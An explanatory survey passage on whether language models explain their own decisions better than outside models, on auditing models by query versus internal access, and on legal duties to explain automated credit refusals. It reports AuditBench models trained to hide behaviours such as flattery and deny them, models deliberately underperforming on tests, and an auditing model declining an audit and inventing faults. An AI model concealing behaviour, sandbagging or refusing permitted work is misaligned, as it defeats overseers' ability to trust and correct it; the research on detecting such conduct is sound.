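Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may be hard to predict anyway.

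Part of the gain has little to do with the model's reasons. Without an explanation, predictors too often guess that a small change to the question will change the answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b made this mistake 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them. Almost any sensible explanation might have a similar effect, wherever it comes from.

To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain for the best three models in each family. The differences were calculated before rounding.

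| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, but explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the same gain. Predictors started at around 70% accuracy, so a 4.3-point difference in NSG amounts to only about one more correct prediction per hundred.

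Some of the difference might come from private reasoning, which a model can draw on when it explains its own answer. Reasoning can't account for all of it, because the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had a small advantage. The advantage also didn't grow steadily with the amount of reasoning when Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

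They conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The comparison is too weak to support this, because the outside model had no training on the target's answers and was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a mix of low salary, junior position, age and education. All five predictors were wrong when they used Sonnet's reasons to predict GPT-5.2's behavior. But an outside model that had seen a few hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions might have learned how much weight it gives to time at the company. Even a surrogate tree could have learned that. The study shows that a model explains itself better than an untrained outsider does, but leaves open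 how well a trained one could do.

### A trained outsider and more varied behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave the outside model that training. They had a strong model look for unexpected behaviour in other models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

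Each experiment became a yes/no question about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the cases in between. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same two model families that Li and colleagues used, on 23,944 questions about each target. The copy did not beat the outside model for either target.

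All four trained explainers matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and only read the transcript. So general knowledge of how language models behave may be enough for most questions that anyone can answer from a transcript. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some edits may have effects that no one can predict without trying them.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. A model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found none on a hint task with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. Alternatively, a wider range of behaviour may need more training data, because both explainers have to learn how the target generally behaves before inside knowledge can help.

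The form of the questions probably matters as well. In the newer study, both explainers saw the target's response and only had to answer yes or no. In Li and colleagues' hint task, they had to work out the target's answer, which is where being a copy helps most. If this is right, the copy's main advantage is that it can reproduce the target's answers, and much of that advantage disappears when the outsider can see them. Anyone with query access can also remove the hint and see whether the answer changes, so these tasks are useful mainly as practice for questions that are harder to check.

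The newer study also found less value in models' free-form explanations than Mayne and colleagues did. Explanations from untrained Qwen models didn't help predictors, and neither did activation oracles or two other tools that read activations. After training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their specific claims were often wrong. The two studies' results may differ because of the material being explained. A model explaining a prediction about an employee can name one of a dozen listed features, and the predictor can see whether that feature has changed, but a long conversation has no such list.

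### Asking models that have had no training

Two studies led by Song tested models without training them to report on themselves. One concerned sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had found that a Gemini model could tell whether its temperature was high or low without access to the setting. In the high-temperature case, the model based its answer on the whimsical wording of what it had just written, and another model could make the same inference from the same text.

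*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge another model's temperature setting as well as their own. Four models judged the temperature behind sentences written at settings of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. Each sentence came from either the judge itself or a different model. According to Barez and colleagues, models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

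This result undermines one claimed example of introspection, but temperature is an odd thing to test because it changes the output probabilities after the network has computed them, so no activation records the setting directly. A model could still have an advantage if it detected that a sentence contained words to which it had given low probabilities, but the result suggests that these models didn't use that information.

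Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared these judgements with the probabilities the models give to sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues also got poor results before training, so the studies agree that simply asking a model about itself is unreliable and disagree only about what training can add.

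According to Barez and colleagues, the most direct evidence for privileged access comes from a different kind of experiment, which also involves no training. Researchers add the direction for some concept to a model's activations, and the model sometimes reports that concept. An outsider who reads only the prompt couldn't identify the concept, because nothing in the prompt reveals it. But noticing an artificial change doesn't show that a model can explain an ordinary decision. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

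### When the explainer drifts away from the target

Training a copy to explain the target also changes how the copy behaves. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this change to find out whether a trained copy describes the original model or itself. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes to its ordinary answers. The answers still changed a little, so on some questions a correct explanation of the original model was no longer correct for the trained one.

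On those questions, the explanations fitted the trained model's new behaviour 79% of the time in a hint task, 82% in a task about moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% in a task about refusing requests. The training examples described only the old behaviour, so the model can't have learned these explanations by imitation. Guo and colleagues also checked that the new behaviour wasn't just easier for any model to explain. These results are better evidence than a copy's higher score that a model's explanations are linked to its own computation, because resemblance could produce that higher score.

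They also found signs of the link inside the model. In the hint task, they swapped activations between pairs of prompts at many positions and measured how the swaps affected the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a version trained without the penalty. That version's answers drifted further, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

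This link is a drawback for someone who wants to explain the original model. Where the two models differ, a trained copy will often describe itself instead of the original, and the user can't tell from the explanation when this happens. The user can at least run both models on the same inputs and measure how often they still agree. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar penalty that kept a copy's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but it didn't make the copy's predictions more accurate.

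## Are explanations from outside enough for auditors and for the law?

A developer that trains a copy of its model as an explainer can run the copy and the original side by side, but most other people who want an explanation can't. A company that rents the model or an auditor who tests it can often only send queries, and someone who was refused a loan may see only the refusal.

### Who has which access

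| Who | What they can usually use |
|---|---|
| The developer | Weights, training data, internal records and unlimited queries |
| A company that rents the model | Queries, and its own records of past cases |
| An outside auditor | Queries, and any documents the developer chooses to share |
| The person a decision affects | Their own data and one decision |

Financial firms often rent AI models from other companies. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites a UK survey in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

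Auditors of the most capable models are often in a similar position. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) states that outside auditors generally have only query access to models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

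Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits, and say the top two aren't feasible yet. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

### The argument against auditing by queries alone

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A large model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of queries can prove that the model has none unless the auditor knows something else about it.

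How much this matters depends on how rare the fault is. If the fault affects a share p of inputs, the chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 4% of inputs, 100 queries all miss it less than 2% of the time. For one that affects one input in a million, even a million queries all miss it 37% of the time.

An auditor with only query access also cannot see the separate parts of a system. If a chatbot declines a harmful request, the model itself may have declined it, or a separate filter may have blocked the model's answer. The difference matters if someone later uses the model without the filter.

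With internal access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of open models. An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities that its developer tried to remove, since a few new examples can bring them back. Some problems are easiest to find in the training data. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked.

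This is good evidence that internal access helps auditors find deliberate attacks and hidden abilities. The case that it gives them better explanations is weaker. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, they argue, the model probably doesn't pander. But a capable model given the prompt "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere in its activations. The classifier would then succeed, and the auditor would still have to query the model to find out whether its answers change.

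### Audits with and without internal access

Casper and colleagues compared techniques rather than whole audits. More recently, researchers have planted faults in models and counted how often auditors with each kind of access find them.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small neural networks on simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. In one network's training data, they under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, as might happen if families take dying relatives home. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited the network using a calculation tool that contained either the network's weights or only a function that returned its predictions.

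| Result | Tool with the weights | Tool with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the under-predicted group | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| False alarm on an unbiased network | 1 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Found a relationship planted in a larger network | 12 of 12 runs | 12 of 12 runs |

Being able to calculate mattered more than having the weights. With the weights in its prompt but no tool, Astra declined the audit in all three runs under a basic instruction. Under a more explicit instruction, it found the group in two of three runs, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. A short search program made the same mistake about the age limit but took less than a second. Liu and Yang designed that program knowing what kind of group to look for.

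This was an easy setting for queries, because the audited network had only 11 inputs and the fault affected one patient in 25. The results provide little evidence about rare faults in large models.

Finding planted faults is also easier than showing that a model has no faults. Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models by queries alone included models with no planted flaw. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on these models, and in 11 of those runs the first problem it listed wasn't in the model.

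In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison on language models. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

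| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, such as writing the start of the model's reply | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best query tools. Some of the models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment. On these models, five of the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best query tool reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, adding a tool that used internals lowered success by nearly four percentage points on average.

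These results don't show that internal access is useless or harmful. The best query tools used another model to write varied prompts, and without that help they were no better than ordinary chat. Three of the five internal tools only read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts. The investigator could have ignored an unhelpful tool, but it often followed false leads instead. One tool steered models towards honesty, and they then admitted to faults they didn't have.

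The successful query tools also require an auditor to write part of the model's reply or have the model continue plain text, and a commercial service may not allow either. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results with similar methods, which did better than reading internals on all three kinds of secret they tested. An auditor limited to ordinary chat would probably get results closer to the 35.5%.

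Exercises with human auditors provide more support for deeper access. In one that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, the three teams with access to a model's weights and training data identified its hidden objective, while a fourth team that could only query the model did not. In another, query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Query tools therefore seem the best place to start, especially for behaviour that appears often. The comparisons don't test Casper and colleagues' point about rare faults, because the researchers chose faults they could reliably produce and measure.

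### Trade secrets and supervised access

Developers worry that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because it carries fewer such risks. Query access also shows how the system behaves in practice. This recommendation is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum need not be enough for every audit. But queries show only how one version behaves on the inputs tried. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to the system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

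Auditors can study a model's internals without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- Auditors send their tests to the developer's servers, which run them without releasing the weights. They can first try the tests on a mock model.
- Auditors work at the developer's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites.
- Contracts and professional rules penalise leaks, as in financial auditing.

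These arrangements still need someone to settle disputes over individual requests. An auditor who asks for the products of weights and activations, for example, might be able to reconstruct the weights from them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That would reduce leaks, but the auditor would have to trust another model's account of the evidence.

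Independent access matters even when a company explains its own model, because the company can give explanations that make the model look better than it is.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that this duty applies even to lenders that use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but that didn't change the duty, which comes from the Act and from Regulation B, the rule that implements it. Lenders that rent a model have the same duty, according to a 2022 legal commentary on JD Supra.

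A surrogate can match every past decision and still give a false reason. Suppose people in the three-feature lender's records have a co-signer exactly when they have low debts. The surrogate "1 if x1 and x3" fits all the records, although the lender's model uses x1 and x2. When the lender refuses someone with a stable income, high debts and no co-signer, the surrogate gives the missing co-signer as the reason. If the applicant finds a co-signer and applies again with the same debts, the lender will refuse again.

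The lender could have caught this with one query, by adding a co-signer to the application and checking whether the model still refused it, which it would have. A surrogate is useful for suggesting reasons, but the lender should test each one on the model before sending it. Sometimes the test has to change several features together. If an applicant has neither a stable income nor low debts, changing only one of these leaves the refusal in place.

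A lender can also calculate Shapley values from the model rather than a surrogate, but it has to choose the background data. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a similar choice for credit scores. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. For the applicant who lacks both features, a background of approved applicants gives x1 and x2 values of −0.5 each, so the lender would list both as reasons. A background with every feature absent would again give only zeros, so the lender would have no reason to report.

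### The procedure "actually applied" in the European Union

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the check had worked. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to a description of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how.

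Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The datenschutz notizen article *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that the information must go beyond general principles and cover the individual case, including how different data could have changed the result.

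Queries work well for showing whether a different input would have changed a decision. A lender can change an applicant's income in the model's input and report whether the decision changes, which is more reliable than using a surrogate's prediction. Showing which data the model used is harder. If changing a feature ever changes the output, the model uses that feature, but a feature that makes no difference in a thousand queries might still matter in some other case. Someone who can read a decision tree can settle the question by checking whether any of its tests involve the feature.

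A lender that relied on the co-signer surrogate would fail this duty too, because it would tell applicants that it had used data it had ignored. High fidelity wouldn't excuse the error, since a surrogate can match a model's outputs without following the model's procedure. But the duty doesn't seem to require the lender to disclose every internal calculation. A short account of which data mattered and how they affected the result could be enough, if it accurately describes the model that made the decision.

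According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority for assessment. This is a form of supervised access, but it follows a request about a decision about one person and isn't a general audit.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation from the company that uses a high-risk system. The company must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, this right can cover a decision that a loan officer makes using a model's score. A surrogate can at most help with part of this explanation, because it imitates the score and doesn't show how much weight the officer gave the score.

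Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has delayed the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in Section 1, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on it in December 2026, although the GDPR duty already applies.

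### What financial supervisors say about LIME and SHAP

Financial supervisors also want to know whether a bank or insurer understands its own models well enough to manage their risks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who give their own views and not those of the BIS, consider LIME and SHAP useful but list several weaknesses. The explanations may not reflect the model's actual decision, small changes to the input can change them drastically, and they may not hold for other cases. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible.

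Insurance supervisors take a similar view. In 2025 guidance, their international association suggests that an insurer could use a complex model if it also uses tools such as LIME or Shapley values and recognises their limits. If the risks are high or the tools aren't good enough, the insurer could consider a simpler model instead.

The same guidance includes a sample explanation telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This is easy to read, but the percentages depend on which drivers the explainer uses for comparison, and they don't show whether a different car would lower the premium. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower" may suit customers better. A bank can check that statement with a single query.

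Supervisors differ more on third-party models. In the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed in 2025, US supervisors accepted that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs. Japanese supervisors allowed banks to use the best information available. Those in the United Arab Emirates were the strictest and considered a third-party model unfit for purpose if a firm didn't fully understand it. Applied literally, that rule would probably exclude every large language model.

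Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose using several explainers together for complex models. That may reveal problems, but explainers often disagree, so a firm would still need to check the explanations against the model's outputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also let firms use some models that fall slightly short of the standard for explanations, if they perform much better than simpler models. In return, firms would have to test the models' stability, monitor their outputs, and be ready to withdraw them quickly. These safeguards could limit a bank's losses, but they wouldn't give a refused applicant the reasons that the law requires.
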